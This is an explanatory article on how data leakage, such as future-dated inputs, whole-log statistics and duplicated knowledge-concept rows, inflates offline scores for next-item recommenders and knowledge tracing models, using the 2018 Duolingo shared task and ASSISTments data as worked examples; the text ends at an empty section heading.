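# Why offline tests of sequential prediction models can overstate live performance, and how to correct them

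## What a held-out score measures and what a live system faces

A sequential prediction model uses the ordered record of a person's past events to predict that person's next event or response. Online shops use such models to choose which products to show a returning customer, and tutoring programs use them to estimate whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Before putting a model into service, developers usually test it by hiding some of the events in stored data, having the model predict them, and comparing the predictions with the record. This is called offline evaluation, and it dominates research because it requires no access to a running service and other groups can repeat it. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied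 on it.

The result of such a test, the held-out score, is useful mainly as an estimate of live performance. Live performance is how well the model predicts when it serves real requests using only the information available at that moment. The estimate can be too high or too low, but several common ways of preparing the test inflate it.

### Predicting the next item and the next answer

In next-item recommendation, the events are purchases, clicks or film ratings, and the model ranks the items in a catalogue by how likely each is to come next. In *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, Kang and McAuley (2018) trained one such model, SASRec, on Amazon product reviews, game reviews from the online shop Steam and MovieLens film ratings. They treated each review or rating as one event. At every position in a user's sequence, SASRec predicts the next item from the items up to that point. Kang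 and McAuley blocked all connections from later positions so that the network's inputs would not include the item it had to predict.

Knowledge tracing applies the same idea to students. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues) represents each past interaction as a pair consisting of a tag for the exercise and whether the student got it right. The model receives the tag of the next exercise and outputs the probability of a correct answer. Tags are often knowledge concepts, which are skills that experts assign to questions, and one question may have several. The label is the true outcome the model has to predict, here correct or incorrect. In one of the paper's examples, a student on the learning site Khan Academy solves two square-root problems, misses a problem on finding where a line crosses the x-axis, and then works through 47 more exercises on lines and their graphs. After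 each answer, the model revises its estimates for every type of exercise.

A careful task description separates what is known before the person acts from what is known only afterwards. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing language models on knowledge tracing, does this explicitly. The model receives the next question's text, skill labels, problem type, correct answer and any answer options. It does not receive the student's response, the number of hints the student will use or whether the student will ask to see the answer. Hint use is easy to include by mistake because it is stored in the same row as the question, even though the student has not yet asked for any hints when the question appears.

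### From an event log to a score

Both tasks start from an event log, a record of who did what and when. The evaluator splits the log into training, validation and test parts, and fits the model's parameters on the training part. The validation part, which some fields call the development part, is for choices such as how long to train or which version of the model to keep. The evaluator computes the score on the test part, and should not use it before those choices are final.

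The leave-one-out split is the usual way to divide data for next-item models. If a user has seven purchases, the first five go into training, the sixth into validation and the seventh into the test. The seventh is the target, the held-out event that the model is scored on predicting, and the model receives the first six as input. Kang and McAuley split their data this way in 2018, and *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) does the same. Mancino and colleagues found a chronological leave-one-out split in about three quarters of the sequential recommendation experiments they surveyed.

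Next-item studies commonly report NDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. With one target per user, the score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1) if the target's rank *r* in the model's list is at most ten, and 0 otherwise. A target in first place scores 1, and a target in third place scores 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5. The reported figure is the average over all targets.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student answers correctly, the common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, if a model assigns mistake probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to two words that a student got wrong, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two that the student got right, it ranks the word the student got wrong higher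 in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

When a test pools many people, a model can earn a respectable AUC solely by telling those people apart. Suppose two students give 100 answers each, and one gets 40 wrong while the other gets 5 wrong. A model that assigns a mistake probability of 0.40 to every answer from the first student and 0.05 to every answer from the second cannot rank either student's answers, so its AUC within each student is 0.5. Over the pooled answers, with ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.75.

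The score also depends on which items the target is ranked against. To save computation, Kang and McAuley ranked each target against 100 randomly drawn items instead of the whole catalogue, which held 3,416 films in their MovieLens data. If a model ranks the true next film 30th in the full catalogue, NDCG@10 is 0. But a random draw of 100 other films contains, on average, fewer than one of the 29 ranked above it, so the same film will usually come first or second and score 1 or 0.63. Mancino and colleagues conclude more generally that a score belongs to the combination of a model and a test protocol, and should not be read as a property of the model alone.

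### One user's order and the calendar

A test can respect one kind of chronological order in a log while breaking another. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, distinguish the local timeline, which is the order of events within one user's history, from the global timeline, which is the calendar order of all users' events.

Suppose Ana makes her last purchase on 3 March and Ben keeps buying until December. A leave-one-out split tests the model on Ana's March purchase after training it on nearly everything Ben bought that year. The blocked connections inside SASRec preserve the order of Ana's own history, but the model's parameters still reflect what Ben did months after the purchase being predicted. A global temporal split avoids this by training only on events before one calendar cutoff and scoring only events after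 it. Ji and colleagues point out that a deployed system follows the global timeline automatically, since it has no later events to learn from.

Prediction time is when the live system must produce a prediction. Availability time is when the system could first read a value, which may be later than the event the value describes. If a customer orders a coat on Monday and sends it back on Friday, a table exported the following month shows Monday's order marked "returned". A live system making a recommendation on Wednesday would have had only the order. Future-information leakage occurs when a model is trained on, or receives as input, anything whose availability time is later than the prediction time. Training on Ben's December purchases is one example, and including the coat's return in the input for Wednesday's recommendation is another.

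Live systems keep receiving information after training ends, so a test that withholds it can understate their performance. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for next-item recommenders. The system serves predictions for perhaps a day or a week before it is retrained. Its parameters stay fixed during that time, but for each request it can use the user's whole history, including events since the training data ended.

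A live system also gets new users. *RecNextEval* (2026), a software tool for testing recommenders along the global timeline, illustrates this with three users and a model trained on events from January and February. The third user has no events in that period, so when they appear, the model must make predictions for a cold-start user, one with no events in training and little or no history at prediction time. A leave-one-out split contains no such users, because every tested user also has events in the training data. To test deliberately on new users, the evaluator needs a user-disjoint split, in which no test user contributes any event to training.

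### The 2018 Duolingo shared task

A public competition from 2018 involved most of these issues. It was a shared task, in which organisers release one dataset and many teams compete to predict the same hidden labels. Settles, Brust and colleagues organised it with data from Duolingo, a language-learning app, and describe it in *Second Language Acquisition Modeling* (2018). They released more than 7 million words from about 6,400 learners' first 30 days on the app, in three tracks: Spanish speakers learning English, and English speakers learning Spanish or French.

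The teams had to predict mistakes word by word. In the chosen exercises a learner translates a sentence or writes down a spoken one, and many sentences have several acceptable answers. Duolingo's software finds the acceptable answer closest to what the learner wrote and marks each word of it that the learner missed. One learner, asked to translate "¿Cuándo puedo ayudar?", wrote "wen can help". The closest acceptable answer was "When can I help?", so "When" and "I" counted as mistakes, and "can" and "help" as correct. The organisers published the matched answer but withheld what the learner had written, because the two together would have revealed the labels.

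The first 80% of each learner's exercises went into training, the next 10% into development and the last 10% into the test. The teams had eight weeks with the labelled training and development data, then ten days to submit up to ten sets of predictions for the unlabelled test data.

The organisers ranked the fifteen teams by AUC, with a mistake as the positive case. Sana Labs had the highest score in every track, but its lead over the team singsound in the English track was not statistically significant.

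| Track | Learners | Words in training / development / test | Winning AUC | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,600 | 2.6 million / 387,000 / 387,000 | .861 | .774 |
| Spanish | 2,600 | 2.0 million / 289,000 / 282,000 | .838 | .746 |
| French | 1,200 | 927,000 / 138,000 / 136,000 | .857 | .771 |

The baseline was the organisers' logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the supplied fields into a probability. The winners averaged the outputs of two more elaborate models: a recurrent neural network, which processes a learner's words in sequence, and a large collection of decision trees. The margin of roughly .09 comes partly from a difference in training data. The organisers trained their baseline on the first 80% of each learner's exercises, whereas the winners, like most teams, added the development part for their final predictions, which gave them more recent answers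 from every learner.

### The winning team's three reservations

The winners, Osika, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), did not present their score as an estimate of live performance. In their own paper, *Second Language Acquisition Modeling*, they wrote that the data came from real use of the app but that the test was not a realistic scenario for choosing what to show a learner, and they gave three reasons.

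One concerns the matched sentence. When an exercise has several correct answers, Duolingo can pick the one closest to the learner's response only after the learner has responded. Suppose the acceptable translations in the example above had also included "When may I help?". If the matched sentence contained "may", the model would have a strong hint that the learner wrote something near that version before it predicted whether the learner got "may" right. The label is hidden, but part of the input depends on the response that the model predicts. A live system choosing the next exercise would have only the prompt and the list of acceptable answers.

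Osika and colleagues also objected that several variables carried information from the future, but they did not say which ones. The published fields include the number of seconds the learner took to submit the response, which does not exist yet when the app selects the exercise.

Their remaining reason was that every learner appeared in all parts of the data, so the test had no first-time users, whose likely mistakes a model must infer from behaviour alone. Unlike the other two problems, this one makes the score misleading only when someone applies it to newcomers. A live system may legitimately train on last month's answers from a learner who returns today, so the Duolingo split would be fair on this point for a service with only returning learners. The team had reason to worry about its own model, because the learner's identifier was the second most informative input to its decision trees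 in all three tracks.

Osika and colleagues named these problems but did not measure their effects by retraining the models without the matched sentence or the future-dated variables, or by scoring them on learners absent from training. We therefore don't know how far below .861 a realistic score would be. The leaderboard still compares fifteen teams under equal conditions, but their order might differ in the app, because some models may have relied more on the unrealistic inputs than others.

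### Four questions for an evaluator

Anyone who runs or judges an offline test has to answer four questions, and the answers should describe the service where the model will run.

For Duolingo, the information available at prediction time depends on how the prediction is used. An app that selects the next exercise has the learner's history and a set of candidate exercises, but it does not have the matched answer or the response time for an exercise the learner has not yet seen.

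The Duolingo test was in one respect harder than real use. The teams had no labels for the last 10% of each learner's exercises, so for the learner with 500 exercises they had to predict the 500th with no label later than the 450th. A live app would normally have marked the 499th by then. Osika and colleagues found that their model's error grew as predictions moved further from the last labelled exercise, and they gave the missing recent answers as one likely cause. A more realistic test might therefore raise the score by supplying recent answers but lower it in other ways, and the net effect is unknown.

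It matters which period a model predicts. The Duolingo split follows each learner's own order, and the published date field counts days since that learner started the course. Day 25 for someone who began on 2 November falls 18 days before day 25 for someone who began on 20 November, and the published fields include no calendar date for aligning the two. Even within a single month, the share of words marked as mistakes rose from 14% in the training part to 16% in the test part, so the later exercises differed from those the models had trained on.

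A test set can leave out people whom a live system serves. Settles and colleagues sampled people who registered and reached at least the tenth row of lessons within November 2015, and excluded anyone who had taken a placement test to skip ahead. So the data are missing learners who gave up in the first week, as well as more advanced beginners. A live app has to make predictions for both groups, and on a learner's first day there is no way to know whether they will reach the tenth row.

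## Listing what is known at the moment of prediction

An evaluator has to work out when the live system could first have read each input value. A prediction at time *t* may use a value *x* only if this availability time, *a*(*x*), is no later than *t*, or *a*(*x*) ≤ *t*. An input calculated from several other values becomes available only after the last of them arrives and the calculation has run.

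Kaufman and colleagues state the rule more generally in *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They define leakage as the introduction of information about the outcome that a model could not legitimately use, and they cite controversies over two public contests, in 2010 and 2011, as evidence that it was a current problem. For a model that predicts a person's next event, whether information is legitimate depends mostly on when it became available.

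### Why the event's date is not enough

Many logs record only the time of the event in each row, so the obvious filter keeps every row dated before the prediction. Suppose a tutoring program has to predict, at 10:00 on 4 March, whether a student will get the next question right. An analyst who exports the log in April finds three earlier answers, all marked right, but the full history shows that they were not always all marked right.

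| Answer | Time of the event | Mark | When the program could first read the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3 March, 09:00 | Wrong | 3 March, 09:00 |
| Question 1, after a teacher corrected the answer key | 3 March, 09:00 | Right | 20 March |
| Question 2, on a tablet with no connection | 4 March, 08:00 | Right | 4 March, 15:00 |
| Question 3 | 4 March, 09:30 | Right | 4 March, 09:30 |

At 10:00 on 4 March, the program had one wrong answer and one right answer. The April export shows three answers, all right, and every row passes the date filter. This happens because the export holds only the latest mark for each question, and because the tablet's answer kept its original date when it arrived seven hours late.

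Fields that are filled in weeks later, like the "returned" mark on the coat order, also pass the filter. IBM's *What is data leakage in machine learning?* gives the example of a column for chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank has reversed. In the training data, that column already contains true or false for every payment, but a fraud detector has to classify a payment before anyone could have disputed it.

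Backfilled columns need more judgement. If a publisher tags all its questions with knowledge concepts in May and applies the tags to January's answers, a strict reading of the rule excludes the tags, because no prediction made in January could have used them. But including them gives a fair estimate of how a future service will perform if experts assigned them from the text of the questions alone and the service will have them from its first day. Including a difficulty rating that the publisher calculated from students' answers would not give a fair estimate, because the January rows would then contain a summary of what students did in February.

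The fix is to store a second timestamp for each value, recording when it became readable, and to keep old versions instead of overwriting them. If a service refreshes a count every night, the second timestamp is the end of the nightly run, and a prediction at noon uses a count that is half a day old. If a log never recorded arrival times, the evaluator can measure the usual delay on current traffic and make each event available in the test only after that delay. This tends to make the score too low, because it also delays events that arrived promptly.

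### The Duolingo record, field by field

As an example, the table applies such an audit to the fields that Settles and colleagues released for the 2018 Duolingo competition. Here, the prediction time is the moment when a learner has opened a session and the app is about to choose the next exercise.

| Field | What it holds | When the app can first read it | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An anonymous identifier | When the learner logs in | Yes |
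| Countries | The countries from which the learner has done exercises | As the learner uses the app in each one | Only the countries so far |
| Days in course | Time since the learner started the course | At any moment, from the clock | Yes |
| Device | Web, iOS or Android | When the session opens | Yes |
| Session type | Lesson, practice or test | When the learner picks one | Yes |
| Exercise format | Translation, translation from a bank of words, or transcription of speech | When the app lists its candidate exercises | Yes, for each candidate |
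| Response time | Seconds the learner took to submit the answer | After the answer | No |
| Words of the reference sentence | The acceptable answer closest to what the learner wrote | After the answer, if there are several acceptable answers | Only if there is a single acceptable answer |
| Grammar tags | Parts of speech, word forms and grammatical links in the reference sentence | At the same time as its words | Only if there is a single acceptable answer |

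This classification is an inference from the organisers' description of the data, because Osika and colleagues did not list the variables they had in mind.

Several of the answers would change if the prediction were made at a different time. When an app plans tomorrow's lesson overnight, it isn't yet known whether the learner will use a phone or a laptop, and it may not be known whether they will choose a lesson or a practice session. Response time still can't be used for any prediction made before the learner answers.

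The country field may contain information from after the moment of prediction. Its description does not specify whether the list of countries grows row by row or covers the learner's whole month. If it covers the month, a record from day 2 may include a country that the learner first visited on day 25. This can't have mattered much to the model in *Grotoco@SLAM* (Klerke, Martínez Alonso and Plank, 2018), because removing the country inputs changed its AUC by no more than .0001 in any of the three language tracks.

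Grammar tags are fixed for a given sentence, but they are available only when the sentence is, because the organisers produced them by running a parser on the reference sentence. The same is true of anything else a team derives from the sentence, such as its length or the word before the one in question.

### How much response time is worth

Response time helps a model because slow answers are more often wrong. In *Feature Engineering for Second Language Acquisition Modeling*, Chen, Hauff and Houben (2018) found that the number of seconds a learner spent on an exercise correlated negatively with the share of its words the learner got right (−.16 to −.18, depending on the track).

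To find out which inputs had helped across the competition, the organisers calculated every team's AUC separately for each learner, which gave about 83,900 values. They then ran a regression for each of sixteen kinds of input, allowing for random differences between learners, teams and tracks. Teams that used response time scored .028 higher, the only clearly significant effect. Days in course came next, at +.023, but its effect was only marginally significant.

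The .028 is not a reliable estimate of how much response time inflated the scores, because teams chose their inputs and algorithms together. The three leading teams in every track (Sana Labs, singsound and New York University) all used response time, and all of them also used recurrent networks or large collections of decision trees. In a separate regression, the organisers estimated the benefit of a recurrent network at +.028 too. The regressions on inputs had no term for the algorithm, so the estimate for response time may include some of the benefit of better algorithms. The 83,900 values also came from only fifteen teams, and with sixteen inputs tested, an average of 0.8 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none had any effect.

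Individual teams' results don't fit the pattern especially well either. *Predicting Second Language Learner Successes and Mistakes by Means of Conjunctive Features* (Bestgen, 2018) describes a linear model that came fifth overall without using response time. Chen and colleagues used response time and finished seventh or eighth in each track.

Better evidence comes from changing one input to one model and leaving the rest alone. Chen and colleagues came closest to this. They added inputs one by one to a model made of decision trees and scored each version on the Spanish track's development data. Adding response time raised the AUC from .7790 to .7828, and the rise was more than three times as large on the data used to train the model. Klerke and colleagues removed response time and days in course together from a logistic regression. This lowered the AUC by .005 in the English track and .004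 in the French track, and did not change it in the Spanish track.

Two stronger models lost far more, but their developers removed several fields at once. In *Modeling Second-Language Learning from a Psychological Perspective*, Rich, Osborn Popp and colleagues at New York University retrained their decision trees without device, session type, format and response time. The AUC fell to .787, far lower than when they removed any other group of inputs. In *CLUF*, Xu, Chen and Qin (2018) at singsound removed the same four fields from a neural network, and its AUC fell from .846 to .779.

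Three of those four fields are legitimate, and they may account for most of the loss. In *Neural sequence modelling for learner error prediction*, Yuan (2018) built a network for the English track that did not use response time. With only the words and the learner's identity, it had an AUC of .784 on the development data. Adding the exercise format raised this to .809, then session type to .825 and device to .834, a total gain of .050 from legitimate fields. Format helps because learners make far fewer mistakes when they can pick words from a bank than when they have to produce them. Because the models differ, we can't subtract Yuan's gain from the other teams' losses to isolate the effect of response time.

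The effect on the winning entry is unknown. Response time ranked fifth among the inputs to its decision trees in the English and French tracks, and outside the top five in the Spanish track. This ranking measures how much the trees gained from each input during training, which can differ considerably from how much they would lose without it. The two smaller experiments suggest that using response time inflated AUC by a few thousandths, although a more flexible model might have gained more from it.

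The response-time column can still be used if the evaluator shifts it by one exercise, so that each prediction receives response times only from earlier exercises. The time a learner took over the previous exercise is known as soon as the learner submits that exercise, and it may reflect fatigue or fluency.

### What the matched sentence gives away

Here is an invented example of how strong a hint the matched sentence can give. Suppose a hundred learners respond to the earlier prompt, which accepts both "When can I help?" and "When may I help?". Seventy write the first, twenty write the second, and ten leave out the verb "can" or "may". Those ten responses are equally close to both sentences, and we assume the software matches them to "When can I help?".

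The data will then contain 80 reference sentences with "can", ten of which have a mistake on that word, and 20 with "may", none of which do. A model that receives "may" as input can predict a correct answer with complete confidence. Before the learner responds, the app can predict only that one learner in ten will miss the verb. Learners who don't know "may" have no mistake on it in the data, because they wrote "can" and the software matched their answers to the sentence with "can".

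The data had no identifier for the exercise, so Osika and colleagues numbered each distinct reference sentence and used that number instead. It was the fourth most informative input to their decision trees in all three tracks, and the word itself was the first. In the English and French tracks, response time was also among the top five. Response time is never available before the answer, and the word and sentence number may not be either when a prompt has several acceptable answers.

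The leak doesn't affect every exercise. When a learner transcribes a recording, the audio determines the sentence, apart from words that sound alike. Translation prompts can have more than one correct answer. In 2020, Duolingo released a separate corpus of more than 3 million sentence pairs to cover the possible translations of English sentences into five other languages. The organisers of the 2018 competition did not report how many of its prompts had more than one acceptable answer.

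No team measured how much the matched sentence added, but Bestgen's results give a rough idea of how much the surrounding words matter. On the French development data, his linear model's AUC rose from .8130 to .8367 when it received the words up to two places away as well as each word itself. Part of that gain is legitimate, because a live app would know the neighbouring words wherever only one sentence is acceptable. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the word itself reveals, as "may" does in the example.

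Deleting a column isn't enough to remove the leak, because the labels belong to the words of the matched sentence. If the evaluator fixed one reference sentence per prompt in advance, a learner who correctly wrote a different acceptable sentence would count as having made a mistake. The evaluator could instead score only prompts with a single acceptable answer, or have the model predict whether the learner will get the whole exercise right, which doesn't depend on the choice of sentence. The model could also make a prediction for every acceptable sentence and weight each one by how likely the learner is to attempt it. All of these require the prompt or the list of acceptable answers, and the competition files contained neither. With those files alone, an evaluator could at best report the transcription exercises separately.

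A field can also leak information if it comes from a later row. The test files contained the inputs for the whole last tenth of each learner's exercises, so a model could use inputs from the last of these exercises to predict the first. Osika and colleagues joined a learner's sentences into one long sequence and had their recurrent network read it in both directions. They said they did this to use all the words within a sentence, but they don't mention preventing information from carrying over between sentences. If it did carry over, words and response times from later exercises could influence earlier predictions. If the app brings back words that a learner has missed, a word's appearance in a later exercise could also hint that the learner missed it earlier.

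### Statistics from the whole log

Information from later rows often enters through statistics that an analyst computes once over the whole log and attaches to every row, typically a question's difficulty. Suppose five students answer a question in turn, and the first two get it wrong and the other three get it right. Over the whole log, 60% of answers are correct. A live system would have had no rate before the first answer, then rates of 0%, 0%, 33% and 50% before the next four.

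The whole-log rate includes later students' answers and the very answer that the model has to predict. Including the answer being predicted can be a severe problem when questions have few answers. For example, if two students answer every question in a large set, each by tossing a coin, nothing could predict the outcomes and the AUC should be 0.5. But a whole-log rate of 100% means that both answers to a question are right, and 0% means that both are wrong, so only a rate of 50% leaves the outcome open. Ranking the answers by this rate alone gives an AUC of 0.875.

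The effect shrinks as answers accumulate, because each one contributes less to the average. If students answer by coin toss, the AUC is about 0.68 with ten students per question and about 0.56 with a hundred. Evaluators can therefore expect the most inflation for rare questions and new products, where a model limited to what is known at prediction time has the least data.

In recommendation, the input that usually leaks later information is popularity. Suppose a shop has sold 40 lamps and 15 fans by 1 June, and after a hot summer the year's totals are 60 lamps and 500 fans. For a customer who buys a fan on 2 June, a live system ranking by popularity would have put the lamp first, but a test that uses the year's totals puts the fan first and scores a hit. The test has used other customers' later purchases as an input, even if the model never trained on them.

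Normalisation, which rescales a column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, has a milder version of the problem. Suppose response times average 10 seconds in the spring, with a standard deviation of 4, and a redesign of the app raises the average to 20 in the autumn, with the same standard deviation and number of answers. A spring answer that took 12 seconds was slower than usual for the spring, at half a standard deviation above the mean. Over the whole log, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is about 6.4, so the same answer is 0.47 standard deviations below the mean, or faster than usual. The scaled value now depends on autumn data, but that data does not directly indicate whether the spring answer was right, so the effect could raise or lower the score.

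A person's total activity reveals how long that person will stay. If a learner has twelve exercises in the whole log, a model predicting the eleventh can infer from the total that the learner is about to quit. Whether this raises the score depends on the model's other inputs. The New York University team grouped each learner's exercises into bursts of activity at least an hour apart, and gave their model the number of bursts and the typical number of exercises in each. When Rich and colleagues removed these and similar inputs about learners' habits, the AUC rose very slightly. The model already had the learner's identity, which was more useful than the inputs they removed.

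Leakage can even lower the held-out score. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page for a dataset-checking tool, describes the reported score under leakage as systematically better than the model's true performance, which is right when the test rows also contain the leak. The score can fall when only the training rows contain it. For example, an analyst might compute each learner's accuracy on each word over the training data and add it to both the training and test rows. If a learner saw a word only once in training, the accuracy on that training row is simply the label. The model learns to rely almost completely on this column, but in the test rows the column reflects only earlier answers. Chen and colleagues tried such an input and dropped it after it did not improve their score on the development data. Most of their other inputs did not improve the score either, and they did not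 investigate why.

### Recomputing inputs or logging them

One remedy is to rebuild every input as it stood at the prediction time. Engineers call these rebuilt inputs point-in-time features. For each labeled row, the software looks up the latest version of each value that was readable by the prediction time and computes the input from those versions alone. In the earlier example, this gives the tutoring program one right answer out of two instead of three out of three.

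Counts and averages are simplest to compute by going through the log in order. At each row, the software stores the current value as the input and only then updates the value with that row's outcome. Rich and colleagues tracked learners' mistakes on each word with a running average of this sort. It starts at *E* = 0, and after each encounter it becomes *E* + *α*(*L* − *E*), where *L* is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With *α* = 0.3, a learner who gets a word wrong and then right has an average of 0.3 after the first encounter and 0.21 after the second, which is the input for predicting the third. Updating first would put each answer into the input used to predict it. If one answered question fills several rows with the same label, the software must store the inputs for all of those rows before updating.

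Commercial data platforms now offer such lookups as a standard function. According to Databricks' documentation, for features drawn from stored tables, its software uses only source data available before each row's timestamp. Google Cloud's *Feature serving* describes lookup functions that apply a cutoff time, which users can call for both training and batch prediction.

The accuracy of these functions depends on the timestamps they receive. If a table records when an answer took place and not when it arrived, the lookup will include the tablet's late answer from 4 March. The Databricks software also takes inputs that arrive with the request, such as the type of device, directly from the labelled row. If someone registered Duolingo's response time as an input of this kind, the software would not exclude it, so a person still has to audit the fields first.

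Even with correct timing, the inputs in a test may differ from those in live use. Soni (2026), in *Real-Time AI Feature Engineering With Spark Structured Streaming and Databricks Feature Store*, uses the term "training-serving skew" for a difference between the features a model receives in training and those it receives when making live predictions. Future information in the training data can cause this skew, and so can ordinary differences in code. If the training code counts days by Greenwich time and the app uses local time, they will sometimes calculate different numbers of days since a learner last saw a word. Using the same feature definitions in training and live prediction reduces this risk. Databricks, for example, can store a description of the features with the model, so that the live system looks up the same ones automatically.

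The other remedy is for the live system to save the exact inputs the model receives each time it makes a prediction, and to add the label when the outcome arrives. The saved inputs can't contain anything from the future unless someone edits them later. They also preserve every delay and missing value in the live service. Klerke and colleagues mention that some response times in the Duolingo data are empty because of logging problems, a kind of fault that a cleaned export can hide.

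Logging provides no history for a new input until the system has collected it for some weeks, and a service that hasn't launched has no log at all. The log also covers only the exercises or products that the system considered. Teams that want to test a new idea on last year's data therefore have to recompute the inputs.

The two methods work best as a check on each other. An evaluator can take a thousand recent requests, recompute their inputs from the stored tables, and compare them with the logged values. If the count of a learner's previous attempts agrees in 990 cases and is too high in the other ten, late-arriving answers are a likely explanation, which the evaluator can check by inspecting those ten requests. An input that passes this comparison is much safer to recompute for older data, where no log exists.

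## Handling answers that are not yet known

A knowledge tracing model predicts a student's next answer largely from the marks on earlier answers, so an evaluator has to check when each mark would have reached the live system. Some tests give the model a mark before the student could have answered, often only because of how an analyst laid out the rows. Others leave out marks that the live system would have had for days.

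### One answer in several rows

Many knowledge tracing models work with concepts instead of individual questions, because each concept has far more answers to learn from. Algebra2005, a dataset of teenagers' answers to algebra questions, has more than 1,500 questions for every concept, according to *pyKT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library for comparing such models. A question with several concepts therefore becomes several rows of data. Suppose a student gets 7 × 8 right and then 4 − 2 + 3 wrong. The second question has two concepts, subtraction and addition, so the software writes two rows and records the wrong answer in both.

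| Row | Question | Concept | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 8 | Multiplication | Right |
| 2 | 4 − 2 + 3 | Subtraction | Wrong |
| 3 | 4 − 2 + 3 | Addition | Wrong |

When the model predicts row 3, its history includes row 2, whose mark is the answer it has to predict. This is label leakage between knowledge concepts. A filter on event dates would not detect it, because the rows are in the right order. In a live system, however, both marks exist only after the student answers.

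To exploit the leak, a model has to infer that two rows belong to the same question. It can do this without a question number, because some concepts regularly appear together. *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) shows that the chance that two rows have the same mark is at least the chance that they come from the same question. If an addition row straight after a subtraction row belongs to the same question nine times out of ten, a model that copies the previous mark will be right on at least 90% of such rows.

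Liu and colleagues call the usual way of scoring these rows one-by-one evaluation. It treats each row as a separate event and lets the model use the marks of all earlier rows. In all-in-one evaluation, the model predicts each concept separately, using only the history before the question, and the evaluator combines the results. If the model gives a 60% chance of success for subtraction and 80% for addition, the evaluator compares the average, 70%, with the student's answer as a single prediction.

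Liu and colleagues compared averaging the predictions with a majority vote, a rule that predicts success only if the model predicts it for every concept, and averaging inside the network before it makes a prediction. Averaging the predictions did significantly worse than an alternative in only one of 48 comparisons, but its lead over the next best method never exceeded .004 AUC.

### How much a copied mark adds

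Suppose every question has two concepts and so takes up two rows. The model has an AUC of .70 on first rows, and on second rows it copies the mark from the first, predicting a probability of 1 or 0. If we draw one row at random from the right answers and one from the wrong answers, each is a first row half the time, so there are four equally likely combinations. When both are first rows, the model ranks them correctly 70% of the time. In the other three combinations, at least one row has a copied mark, and the ranking is always correct because a copied 1 is higher than every ordinary prediction and a copied 0 is lower. The pooled AUC over all rows is therefore .25 × .70 + .75 = .925, although the model would achieve .70 in live use.

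If copies make up the same share *f* of the rows for right answers and for wrong answers, they raise the AUC from *A* to (1 − *f*)²*A* + 1 − (1 − *f*)². With *f* = 0.2, an AUC of .70 becomes .81.

Liu and colleagues measured the inflation by scoring up to ten models both ways on each of four mathematics datasets. The table gives their results for DKT, the model from *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, and the score the formula predicts. The last column gives the average inflation over all the models.

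| Dataset | Concepts per question | DKT, all-in-one | DKT, one-by-one | Formula | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments2009 | 1.20 | .742 | .826 | .820 | .084 |
| Algebra2005 | 1.36 | .815 | .922 | .900 | .131 |
| Bridge2006 | 1.01 | .801 | .803 | .807 | .001 |
| NIPS34 | 1.01 | .768 | .774 | .775 | .005 |

Both DKT columns score individual rows, so they differ only in the marks the model could use. The formula is approximate here because it takes the share of copies from the average number of concepts per question, and students may answer some questions more often than others. Still, the close match suggests that DKT copies the mark almost whenever it can. The inflation almost disappears where nearly every question has a single concept.

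The leak also hides differences between models. On Algebra2005, an attention-based model called SAINT had an all-in-one AUC of .666, compared with .815 for DKT. The leak in one-by-one evaluation raised SAINT to .905 and DKT to .922, which reduced the gap from .148 to .017. AKT, another attention-based model, ranked first on this dataset with the leak and fourth without it. But AKT was first again when Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions and scored whole questions, so in this case the model with the highest leaking score happened to be the best one.

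Liu and colleagues found the error in many public implementations, including those of AKT and two other widely cited models. They believe it explains why they could not reproduce many published results. Earlier papers reported AUCs for DKT on ASSISTments2009 ranging from .73 to .82. The original code of another model, ATKT, used later answers to predict the current one, and once they fixed this, ATKT also no longer matched its published results.

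### Copies in the downloaded file

Sometimes the duplicate rows are already in the data. ASSISTments is a free online tutoring platform for mathematics, and the first public release of its 2009–2010 data listed each answer once for every concept it was tagged with. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (Minn, Yu and colleagues, 2018) removed the duplicates after Wilson had warned that they made up about 25% of the records and inflated DKT's scores. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 176,103 (38%) of the 459,208 rows with a concept tag were repeats.

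Padi and colleagues found the problem through a simple input, the share of right answers among a student's last ten rows. When they used it alone to predict the mark, its AUC was .674 on the first row of each answer and .965 on the repeated rows. They had calculated the share from earlier rows only, but for repeated rows, those earlier rows included copies of the current answer.

Padi and colleagues compute the AUC of each input on its own and look for implausibly high values, a check that takes little enough computation to run on any dataset. After they rebuilt the data with one row per answer, no history input scored above .697, and their complete model reached .786. An input that scores .965 by itself must therefore contain the label in some form. They also cite a 2016 study by Xiong and colleagues in which removing the duplicates lowered DKT's AUC from about .86 to between .73 and .75.

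The platform's maintainers have since published a corrected file. In *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, Saputra (2026) reports that it contains 283,105 answers with a usable mark and concept, the same number that Padi and colleagues obtained by removing repeats from the old file. But other versions are still in use under the same name. Saputra compared the corrected file with a widely used copy and found different sequences for 817 of the 4,148 learners who appear in both. The cause is unknown, but duplicates alone cannot explain the difference because the copy has fewer answers than the corrected file. Evaluators should record which file a score comes from. Even the corrected file doesn't prevent the leak if the training code splits each question into several rows again.

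### What the leak does to training

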